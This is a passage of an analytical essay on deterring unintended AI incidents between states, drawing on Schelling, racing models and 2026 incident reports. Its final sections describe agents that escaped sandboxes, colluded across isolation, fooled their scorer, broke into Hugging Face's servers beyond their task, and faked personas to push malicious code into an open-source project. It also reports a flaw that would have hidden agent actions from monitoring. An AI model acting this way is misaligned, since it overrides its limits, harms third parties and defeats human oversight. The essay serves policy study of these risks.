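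Abecassis doubts that sabotage could come close to that. Developers watch their training runs closely and can return to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both without stopping either, though he admits the sample is small. He concludes that a rival would probably have to threaten targets beyond the project itself to deter a determined state. That would be deterrence by punishment again, with a higher risk of escalation.

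Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage is useful even if it doesn't stop a project. A state that expects sabotage has to spend some money on protection instead of research, and it may choose less risky methods. They want to delay superintelligence for some years while states build up inspections, which is a more modest aim than preventing it.

The threat to sabotage also has to be believable, and a rival can try to deter it in turn. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues likewise find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's "ostensibly harmless activity". But if a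 rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed, they think leaders might take risks like those of the Cuban missile crisis.

Better protection of AI projects could make the arrangement more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, two of the same three researchers, had argued in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if projects were well protected, rivals could threaten only missile strikes. A state might then fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed the most advanced system was training there.

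Sabotage might even cause some unintended crossings. A model that a rival has secretly damaged in training may not behave as its developer expects from testing. After a crossing, the developer's government could also blame the crossing on sabotage, perhaps sincerely.

### Whether an uncontrolled AI could be deterred

Threats of sabotage are aimed at the people who build an AI system. Once the system is acting outside anyone's control, there may be no one left to threaten. Wildeford and Delaney ask whom a state would punish if an autonomous swarm with no clear operator attacked it. If there is no one to punish, the remaining possibility is to deter the system itself.

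Generous and colleagues think this would probably fail, because an uncontrolled, self-preserving AI is unlikely to share the incentives that deterrence relies on. Once it could copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own computing power or energy, even military force might stop working.

Gruetzemacher is more hopeful about deterring an AI that plans to take power from humans. Such a system would have to consider that governments could cut off the data centres, networks and electricity it runs on. He argues that the better prepared governments are to do this, the less certain the AI's plan becomes, which could deter it. But the AI has to believe the threat, and it might bet that no government would switch off its own power grid. Gruetzemacher therefore counts secure food supplies and backup power as part of the deterrent, since they make a shutdown less harmful and so easier to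 order. He doesn't extend the argument to accidents, and the threat wouldn't have deterred the agent in the port case, which had no plan to take control from humans.

The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Generous and colleagues mainly ask whether retaliation would frighten an AI, whereas Gruetzemacher relies on the AI expecting to fail. An AI indifferent to punishment could still drop a plan it expected to fail. A self-preserving AI also has something to lose, at least until it has spread too many copies of itself for anyone to remove them all.

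Both arguments are theoretical, and Gruetzemacher points out a case that counts against his own. A system that knows its developer will soon replace it may take large risks, because it gains nothing by waiting. Developers now replace their leading models every few months.

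## Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance

A threat to sabotage a rival's AI project is hard to believe if carrying it out could start a nuclear war. Schelling addressed the same problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A government that would never choose nuclear war cannot convincingly threaten to start one, but it can convincingly threaten to raise the risk of one, because it would probably come through unharmed. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance.

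Schelling compared this kind of threat to two people in a rowing boat. If one of them says he will drown them both unless the other rows, she won't believe him, but if he rocks the boat so that it might tip over, she has a reason to row. This works only if the boat could really capsize. In the purest version Schelling imagined, a government sets up a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day. An unlucky spin starts a total war, and nobody can stop the box until the other side gives in.

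In a real crisis, false alarms, mechanical failures, panic and officers who misuse their authority could all start a war that neither side wants. Schelling thought such accidents were more likely when tension was high and forces were on alert. He pictured the brink of war as a curved slope, steeper towards the bottom, on which a person may slip despite trying hard not to.

The possibility of an accident gives Schelling's threat its force, whereas in the port case an accident defeats an ordinary threat. But in Schelling's threat the accident is the punishment, and the act he wanted to prevent was still deliberate, such as a Soviet move against Berlin.

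### How much risk a side will accept

The political scientist Robert Powell has built formal models of such crises. In *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (2003), he treats them as contests in which each side raises the risk until one side finds it too high or events get out of control. He defines a state's resolve as the greatest risk of a nuclear strike that it will accept to prevail.

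In the simplest form of the model, a side gains V if the other gives way, loses D if disaster strikes, and gets nothing if it gives way itself. If the risk of disaster is r, holding on is worth (1 − r) × V − r × D on average. That is better than nothing as long as

r < V / (V + D)

If a side gains V = 10 when its opponent yields and loses D = 100 in a disaster, it yields once the risk of disaster passes about 9%. If D were 1,000, it would yield at about 1%. Yielding may also bring a loss, such as humiliation, which raises the risk the side will accept. If that loss is 5 and D is 100, the side holds out until the risk is nearly 14%.

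Suppose Schelling's wheel carries a 1% chance of disaster each week, and one side will accept a total risk of at most 9%. If that side expects its opponent to hold out for nine weeks, it faces a total risk of 8.6% and stays in. If it expects ten weeks, the total is 9.6% and it should give way at once.

In Powell's account, no crisis occurs if both sides know which is more resolute, because the less resolute side sees that it would lose and gives way before any risk arises. Crises happen when each side thinks it is probably the more resolute. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, whom Powell quotes on the Cuban missile crisis, found that leading officials believed a nuclear war could come without a cold-blooded decision by either side. They accepted some risk of war and consciously used that risk to affect what the Soviet Union could do.

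### A shared danger that someone can stop

Such a threat can work only if the danger threatens both sides and the side under pressure can stop it from growing by complying. Schelling wrote that making disaster certain is no use to a side that would share in it, but that creating a moderate risk of disaster can work if the other side can comply before the accumulated risk grows too large.

The port case lacks both, because the harm fell only on country B and the break-in was over before B could demand anything.

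Permanent loss of control over a very powerful AI system would endanger everyone, as Hendrycks and colleagues argue. Whether anyone could still prevent it depends on how quickly a developer or government can halt the system's training or use. Suppose a training run in country A has five months left, and each month carries a 3% chance that the developer loses control for good. A's government values the finished system at 10 and the disaster at −100, so it will accept a risk of up to 9%. If it can halt the run within a month, it avoids the 11.5% risk of the other four, so halting is better. But the government may first have to find out about the run, give itself the power to stop it, and trace copies of the system in other data centres. If this takes four months, halting avoids only the last month's 3% risk, and A does better to carry on. The risk over the full five months is 14% in both cases,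 but only the part that A can still avoid should affect its decision.

A company that runs a model only on its own servers can switch it off, but once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers anyone needs to run a copy, it can't recall them. If a system has copied itself to computers that nobody has identified, no government can comply with a demand to stop it, so a threat can no longer reduce the danger. The threat could have influenced only earlier decisions, such as whether to start the training run or publish the weights.

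### Pointing to one's own uncontrolled AI

A government could use the danger of its own AI to pressure another government. Suppose A wants B to lift its limits on exports of computer chips, and announces that it will run its most capable system with few safeguards until B lifts them. The AI project takes the place of Schelling's box. A government that does this openly takes a real risk, unlike one that orders an attack and then blames its AI.

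Schelling pointed out that a state cannot raise the risk of war just by announcing that it was 2% ready for war yesterday and is 7% ready today. It has to do something that leaves everyone less sure of keeping control. A would therefore have to actually weaken its safeguards, which would make unintended crossings more likely, whatever else A gained.

AI projects also offer no good counterpart to the box, which its owner can't stop until the other side gives in. If A can halt its AI project at any time, B can wait for A to back down, since A is in danger too. But B gains nothing by lifting the export limits if A can't halt the project afterwards. A would need a project that it could stop after B complied but not before, and it would have to convince B of both.

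The risk also depends on how quickly the crisis ends. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, models conventional wars between nuclear states as having, at any moment, some chance of turning nuclear and some chance of ending conventionally. The total nuclear risk therefore depends on which tends to happen sooner. The same arithmetic can be applied to A's threat. If the system would take 100 weeks on average to escape control, the total risk is about 5% when B's compliance and A's shutdown together take five weeks on average, and about 17% when they take 20. A side that accepts a risk of at most 9% would make the threat in the first case but not in the second, because its limit is about ten weeks.

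Schram also finds that the risk gives states a reason to end a conflict fast, sometimes by harsher means. He offers this as an explanation for why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian Revolution of 1956 so decisively, even though Western intervention was possible. For the same reason, B might sabotage A's project in the first week instead of bargaining.

Schelling noted that governments seldom advertise their failings, so an open threat of this kind is unlikely. It is easier to imagine an unspoken version, in which other governments offer A chips or technical help because they fear its careless laboratories, and A then has less reason to make the laboratories careful.

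### Promising only a chance of retaliation

Country B might threaten only that it may retaliate, hoping to avoid having to punish what it believes was an accident. Schelling thought that keeping the enemy guessing in this way was often a mistake. If the choice remains with B, A can work out that B would usually prefer to do nothing after an accident. The uncertainty has to come from something that B doesn't fully control. President Kennedy left much less to chance, at least in words, when he promised in October 1962 to answer any missile fired from Cuba with a full attack on the Soviet Union.

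One of Schelling's reasons for threatening a risk of war instead of certain war was that an opponent may be unable to stop its own agents, allies or commanders in time. This reason fits unintended crossings surprisingly well. A threatener that promised all-out war must then start it or lose credibility, but one that threatened a one-in-twenty chance of war can take the risky step and will probably avoid war. If no war follows, the threat is not discredited, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette doesn't show that the game is safe. Schelling thought a moderate risk might still deter the opponent in whatever remained within its control. In the port case, A would still control how much care it requires of its companies.

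But making the punishment a matter of chance doesn't lower its cost to B relative to its cost to A. In the earlier worked example, sanctions had to cost their target about four times as much as they cost B. Suppose that A's government decides how much care to take, and that B replaces the sanctions with a step that has a one-in-twenty chance of ending in disaster for both. To have the same effect, the disaster would have to cost A 20 times as much as the sanctions, or more than $50 billion, and B would take the step only if the disaster cost B less than about $13 billion. The disaster must still cost A roughly four times as much as it costs B, so one that hurts both countries about equally falls far short.

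In Schram's model, when deterrence depends on whether the defender is willing to fight back, a greater risk of nuclear war makes fighting worse for the defender too. The defender may then need larger conventional forces to stay willing to fight.

Chance is useful mainly when a punishment can't be made smaller. In Schelling's boat, the only available punishment was drowning, so a small probability of drowning had to stand in for a small punishment. B can choose a smaller punishment, such as a modest fine or a one-month market closure.

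Some crossings would create a shared risk without any decision by B. If an agent from A broke into B's missile-warning network during a crisis, B's officers might take the intrusion for the start of an attack. Schelling thought a danger of this kind could deter even if nobody had planned it as a threat. The danger gives A's government a reason to keep agents well away from such networks, but only if its ministers have thought of it beforehand.

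*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes war games involving break-ins of this sort, run by Jacquelyn Schneider and two colleagues. Many players who could exploit a weakness in their opponent's nuclear command systems did so, and in one scenario between 11% and 21% of the groups with such an exploit launched a nuclear attack. This suggests that access to these systems is dangerous in a crisis. It doesn't measure how a government would react to finding somebody else's stray agent there, because the groups that launched were the ones with the access.

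### Handing retaliation to a machine

B could also give up its own choice by letting a computer retaliate. A leader may back down at the last moment, but a computer launches when its conditions are met, even if the result is ruinous, unless its programmers have arranged otherwise. *Delegating Destruction* (2026), by the political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, tests whether automation makes a nuclear threat more believable. An early version was titled *Out of the Loop Again*.

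The nearest real case is Dead Hand, a Soviet system from the Cold War. Once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked its communications link to the leadership. If the link was dead, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker, who made the final decision.

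In the experiments, British respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. He keeps control of the launch in one version, while in the other an AI system launches automatically if Russian sensors detect the NATO action. In both versions, British and American intelligence has confirmed the order. Schwartz and Horowitz then asked how likely a Russian launch was if NATO went ahead, and whether Britain should take part.

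| Sample | A launch seemed more likely under automation | Respondents were less willing to defy the threat | An accidental launch seemed more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes | Yes, by over 13 points |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Yes | Not by a statistically significant amount | Yes |
| 117 members of parliament, October 2024 | No, about 39% in both versions | Yes, by about 9 points | No |

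In the first experiment, 20% of those who read the automated version strongly opposed defying Putin, compared with 10.9% of the other participants. Still, 42% to 47% supported defying him, depending on the version. The second experiment was a harder test because Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentences stating whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision.

Automation made members of parliament more cautious, which is odd because it didn't make them think a launch was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have been less sure of their estimate when nobody could bargain with the machine, or may have found backing down easier to justify to voters. Each member read both versions, in random order. This gets more data from a small sample but may lead people to notice what the researchers are comparing.

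These are survey answers, and no respondent faced a real decision about defending Estonia. Respondents were also told as a fact that the system was on. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz concede that a real government could hardly verify this, because no state would share the source code and some would bluff. They call the changes in attitude meaningful but modest.

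The scenario is also a limited guide to unintended crossings, because NATO's leaders choose whether to defy the threat and no version includes an AI system crossing the line by itself. An automatic threat could still lead a government to demand more care from its companies, but so could fines set in advance, and a mistaken fine can be repaid.

An automatic military response to an accident could cause a second accident. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American nuclear strike, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and didn't pass it on. A computer with authority to launch would have needed some other way to detect the error. If an AI agent attacked, the computer would also need a way to determine that the attack was real but that no government had ordered it.

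*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at RAND, describes a war game in which players fought a future conflict with autonomous weapons. Players put these weapons into autonomous modes to signal resolve, and the speed of the machines led to escalation that nobody had intended. A single exploratory game can show that players can cause such escalation, but not how often it would happen, and Wong and colleagues recommended playing more scenarios. The game also predates the present generation of AI agents, so it reveals little about how they would behave.

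Leaders might still be tempted to automate. In The Atlantic's *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, Schneider said that in many of her games, players who feared a total breakdown of command wanted to fully automate their nuclear launches. The games were short and deliberately stressful, and players had little time to consider what might go wrong.

Schwartz and Horowitz want governments to reject automated launch. They propose that states announce in advance that they will punish any country they find building such a system, for example with economic sanctions. This would be an ordinary threat of punishment, aimed at a decision that a government makes deliberately and can reverse. They also favour a binding agreement against automated launch, although they expect compliance to be extremely hard, if not impossible, to verify.

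## Whether fear of one's own AI makes outside punishment unnecessary

The threats considered so far all come from abroad. They would be unnecessary if governments already feared their own AI enough to insist on care. Strategists use the term self-deterrence for restraint that comes from fear of what one's own weapon would do to oneself. A government that might permanently lose control of an AI system has an obvious reason for such restraint. In the port case, country A's government had no such reason, because the cranes that stopped were in country B.

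### How much of the harm falls at home

Suppose a crossing costs the world $10 billion, and care works as in the earlier example: it costs $100 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a crossing from 10% to 2%. Care then prevents an expected $800 million of harm a year. A government that expects a share s of the harm to fall on its own country takes care unprompted if

s × $800 million > $100 million

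which means that s must exceed 12.5%. If the harm fell on countries in proportion to the size of their economies, only the United States and China would pass that mark. But a break-in does most of its damage to whoever owns the system, and that may be somebody in a country with no AI industry at all.

An outside penalty matters when a government bears less than 12.5% of the harm. A government that bears 5% saves its country $40 million a year by taking care, so the penalty has to make up the other $60 million of the $100 million yearly cost. If the chance of punishment after a crossing is one half, the penalty S has to exceed $1.5 billion.

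Care also takes time, which is expensive in a race. Suppose A's companies are competing for a lead in AI worth $100 billion to the country, and the delay lowers their chance of winning it by half a percentage point. Care now costs $600 million a year instead of $100 million. The table gives the penalty that S must exceed with and without the race.

| Share of the harm that falls at home | No race | Race for a $100 billion prize |
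|---|---|---|
| 0% | $2.5 billion | $15 billion |
| 5% | $1.5 billion | $14 billion |
| 10% | $0.5 billion | $13 billion |
| 25% | no penalty needed | $10 billion |
| 80% | no penalty needed | no penalty needed |

If the delay cost a full percentage point, even a government that bore all the harm would not take care unprompted.

Self-deterrence works better when the harm is larger. If a crossing would cause $10 trillion in harm, a government that bears 0.1% of it would take care despite the race. But a system powerful enough to cause that much harm would probably be worth far more than $100 billion to whoever controlled it.

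### Racing towards a shared disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI in which a disaster is equally bad for everyone. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. When e, the enmity between teams, is 1, losing is as bad as disaster.

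Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε becomes ε/μ more likely to win, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The lower safety also makes its AI ε more likely to fail, but this matters only if it wins, which has probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is

1 − μ/(en)

or zero if μ is at least en. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, disaster has a 50% chance. With five teams it has an 80% chance. If e falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions. Information makes things worse here. If the two bitter rivals each know their own capability, or everyone's, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%.

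Adding an outside penalty to this model raises safety considerably. If a team whose AI causes a disaster also pays a penalty worth half the prize, the two rivals raise their safety from 0.5 to about 0.83. If the penalty is worth the whole prize, they take full precautions. Because the penalty falls only on the team responsible, it gives each team a reason to let its rival finish first, which the disaster doesn't do because it harms a team whoever causes it. Someone must still be able to collect the penalty after the disaster.

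Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think states have better reasons for restraint than such models suggest. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would overpower any rival's military. If so, they argue, losing control of it would threaten the state that built it as much as anyone. They add that the advantage would be decisive only if the AI improved extremely fast, which is when control is hardest. They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would race whatever the other did.

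They also describe how a government that fears its own AI could still build it. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it regards Chinese dominance as being as bad as losing control, it builds. It would stop if it put the chance of a Chinese system below 10%. The threat of outside punishment can therefore matter even to a government that fears its own AI, because the threat also changes what that government expects its rival to do.

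How much a state fears catastrophe also matters. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), models two states that each either pause or race. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose the states are evenly matched, the loser gets nothing, and luck plays a small part. By the paper's formulas, each state will pause alongside a pausing rival if it thinks catastrophe is more than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. It will pause while its rival races only if it thinks catastrophe is more than about 8.9 times as bad. Between those figures, both states may pause or both may race, depending on what each expects the other to do.

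Outside punishment could deter states from racing when fear of their own AI is too weak to do so. If catastrophe is only as bad as winning is good, a guaranteed penalty equal to about 7% of the value of winning would keep either state from racing against a rival that pauses. Against a rival that races, the penalty would have to be about 22%. Governments choose whether to race, so the threat would meet the classical conditions for deterrence.

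An article published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, takes the opposing view. It says Washington and Beijing are in a "suicide region", where each knows the technology is unsafe but is more afraid of the other getting it first. The article concludes that ignoring the risk of extinction is rational, because both sides share that risk but only the winner gains supremacy.

That conclusion goes too far, since a state that shares a risk still bears part of it. It also assumes that a state that holds back is certain to be defeated. In Katzke and Futerman's example, a government certain that its rival would build the system would build its own even at a 90% risk of losing control, but it would stop if it thought the rival unlikely to build. Whether states are in the suicide region therefore depends partly on what they can verify about each other.

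Companies have less reason for restraint than governments, because they bear less of the harm. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories during the period in which AI goes from automating programming to surpassing human scientists. Each laboratory bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. When they race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A common rule on how much computing power goes to research would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions taken from a published scenario, not estimates, so the comparison between the two cases is more useful than the individual figures.

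Gan attributes about 65% of the gap in risk to competition for the prize and the rest to each laboratory bearing only part of the danger. If the racing risk is 25% instead, competition for the prize explains about 44%. A penalty that made each laboratory pay for all the harm it might cause would therefore close only part of the gap. Restraint by one laboratory also achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly.

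### What companies stopped in 2026

In the summer of 2026, two leading developers slowed down after their agents had broken into other organisations' computers. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It held back larger runs for future versions of Astra, its most capable model, and restarted the largest on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for unreleased models for several weeks and suspended outside tests of those models' hacking skills.

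OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time it stopped training its most capable models altogether. It had teams of agents try to escape from its test environments and fixed the flaws they found, including previously unknown ones in open-source software. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

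In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

No foreign government had threatened either company with sanctions over these episodes, so some restraint is possible without an outside threat, but the restraint was limited. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, points out that neither company had fully paused by early September, and that both had stopped only the work they could not yet trust. Two weeks, or 11 days, is also short compared with the 51 extra months in Gan's model.

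Other evidence points towards less restraint. Anthropic had promised to pause the training of powerful models if their abilities outran its means of controlling them. In February 2026 it dropped that promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The racing models predict this, since a pause harms a company most when a rival is close. The new policy has a published list of safety goals, which Anthropic calls "no hard commitments", and a risk report every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

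The American government has not asked companies to slow down. Rendall and colleagues note that Donald Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. The accord contains no penalties and no limit on speed, and Gan's model implies it will not slow the race. China's position is less clear. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, although the head of Alibaba, one of its largest technology companies, has announced a plan to reach it.

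### Fear of harm, lawsuits or lost customers

The companies may have paused because they feared what their models would do, feared lawsuits, or feared losing customers. OpenAI gave the first reason, writing in August that the risks of testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. The best evidence for this explanation is its decision on 7 August to slow work on Astra because it expected danger from the model's hacking abilities, although Astra had played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face.

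That danger threatened outsiders most, but an agent that escapes from a test environment may also move through the developer's own systems, so a company has some reason to fear it for its own sake. Reviewers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored inside OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

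The same article reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Any of them that suffered losses might sue, and a company that paused because it feared lawsuits would be unlikely to say so publicly.

Commercial motives can discourage caution, because delay costs money, but they can also encourage it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes significant costs and delays to OpenAI's research, and new monitoring that adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it covers. But a business customer would not want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so a company that cared only about sales might also have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI kept working on customer-facing products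 during the August pause.

Fear of its own AI, the threat of lawsuits and pressure from customers would each have led a company to pause soon after a publicised break-in, so the timing doesn't show which one caused the pause. A long pause after an incident that no outsider knew about would be better evidence of fear, because the company would face no pressure from lawsuits or customers. No such pause has been reported, though a company might not announce one.

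### Biological weapons

Governments have already had to deal with weapons that could harm their own countries. When President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, he said their consequences were unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable and might include global epidemics. This is a nearly pure case of self-deterrence, but the United States gave up little, because it had nuclear weapons and many American officials doubted that biological ones had much military use.

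The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme, which came to include smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. At least 66 people died, according to an investigation by the biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues, published in *Science* in 1994. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the programme, gave a second-hand account in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999), in which workers removed a clogged filter and the next shift started the machinery without a new one.

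All the known deaths were in the Soviet Union, so it bore 100% of the harm, compared with 12.5% in the worked example. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the programme continued through the 1980s. The people who died lived and worked downwind of the laboratory, while the officials who decided its future were mostly in Moscow. Many of those officials also believed that the Americans were secretly continuing their own programme, and in Katzke and Futerman's account this belief keeps states racing.

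Fear of infecting one's own side may help explain why no state has launched a large attack with a contagious disease since the Second World War. But leaders who fear using a germ weapon can still tolerate a careless laboratory, because a leak, unlike an attack, happens without anyone deciding on it. An unintended AI crossing during a test is much more like a leak than an attack.

The Soviet Union also had little to fear from other governments. The convention provides for no inspectors, and a state that suspects a violation can complain only to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

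## Test results and incident reports on how well developers control their models

A penalty for carelessness can prevent crossings only to the extent that care prevents them. The figures for care in the worked example were invented. Evidence about the real figures comes from tests of AI models and from published accounts of tests that went wrong, both of which became much more common in 2026.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

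The most complete record is of the break-in at Hugging Face. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models find and exploit flaws in software. Its agents worked in sandboxes, computing environments sealed off from the rest of the network. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards used in its released products to measure everything the models could do. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never intended to release.

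*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers at METR and one at Redwood Research, traces how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to isolate from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Many were working on tasks that turned out to be impossible, because the flaw they had to exploit offered no way in. They worked together to fool the program that scored them, and by the afternoon of 11 July roughly 700 had joined the attack. Some joined even though they noted in their written reasoning that it was outside their task.

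According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories. They went from the first server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face's reconstruction, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. The agents opened no customer content except five datasets that seemed connected with the test.

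Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, through monitoring that uses AI to sort security alerts, and went public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows that it did not yet know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI got in touch a day later, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert showed OpenAI that agents were attacking its internal systems. While investigating, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on 20 July the two companies compared their findings. OpenAI took nine days from the first break-in to learn that its own agents were responsible, while the company in the port case took two.

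Hugging Face concluded that the agents carried out the attack to steal the answers to the test, but Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, think they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. Some agents had already found a way to produce the right answers without solving the tasks, but they assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would also check their method. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had built no such check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone. A developer would have struggled to predict a break-in based on its agents' wrong guess about how it scored them.

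### Two months of warnings

OpenAI could have predicted that its agents would try to get out, because they had been trying since May. On 8 May an agent with a task it couldn't finish offline tried to reach the internet and failed. Within a week, other agents were leaving each other notes. The table lists the events that followed, as OpenAI reported them.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
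|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet | A team noticed some of this at about the same time |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of a software service they shared | Staff on call investigated an alert and advised that the test could go on |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Took it offline, found the takeover, closed the flaws and restarted its cyber tests |
| 8–9 July | Reached the internet again through a different, previously unknown flaw | Did not notice before 19 July |
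| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Found no evidence of its agents' part until 20 July |
| 19–20 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | Stopped the test and found the link to Hugging Face |

At least two of these were decisions that a threat of punishment might have changed. On 27 June staff let the test continue, and on 7 July OpenAI restarted its cyber tests, a day after finishing its repairs. Waiting another week would have cost OpenAI roughly what closing the route would have cost the company in the port case. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded earlier to some of the early signals.

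The threat of punishment influences only people who know they have a decision to make. When OpenAI made its repairs in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know how significant the agents' messages were. A heavier penalty might have made staff pass on such news sooner, or made them more reluctant to write it down.

OpenAI's repairs show how hard prevention is. The company closed the flaws it had found, but within two days agents had found another. After 20 July, OpenAI finally shut off this route by removing the shared service from that research environment and, at first, blocking all outgoing connections. It could have done the same in May, though some of its research needs outside software.

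Training may also be part of the cause. The agents that rebuilt the message system on 8 July had trained while the earlier one was running, so the failure in May may have contributed to the one in July. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported that the company concluded this was as much a failure of alignment, meaning what the model had learned to pursue, as of security.

Nobody independent has judged how careless OpenAI was. OpenAI limited Wijk and colleagues to a period beginning on 26 June, which left out the events of May, and excluded its own response from their investigation. They spent six days on its premises and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They stand by their conclusions but admit that some of their judgement calls reflected a wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident,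 METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for inquiries that would also examine whether training had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned fixes address its causes. METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months.

Other cases did not depend on an undiscovered flaw. Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations during tests. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), someone had misconfigured a test environment run by an outside firm and left it connected to the internet. This is almost the same as the port case, and ordinary care would have prevented it.

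### The British government's own tests

Crossings can also occur in tests run by the people whose job is to prevent them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise in July 2026 in which agents had to break into a simulated network. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs.

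| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm but thinks only human vigilance prevented it in several cases.

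The activity continued from 25 to 28 July before a general security monitor flagged it. AISI then stopped every run within an hour. AISI had no monitor designed to watch the tests as they ran.

The rates of 21% of runs for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol are striking but rough, because the runs were not independent. The actions came mainly from one long effort by one agent, and later agents reused accounts it had left behind. A clean record in 44 runs also proves little about the other five models, since it would fit a true rate of up to about 7% even if those runs had been independent.

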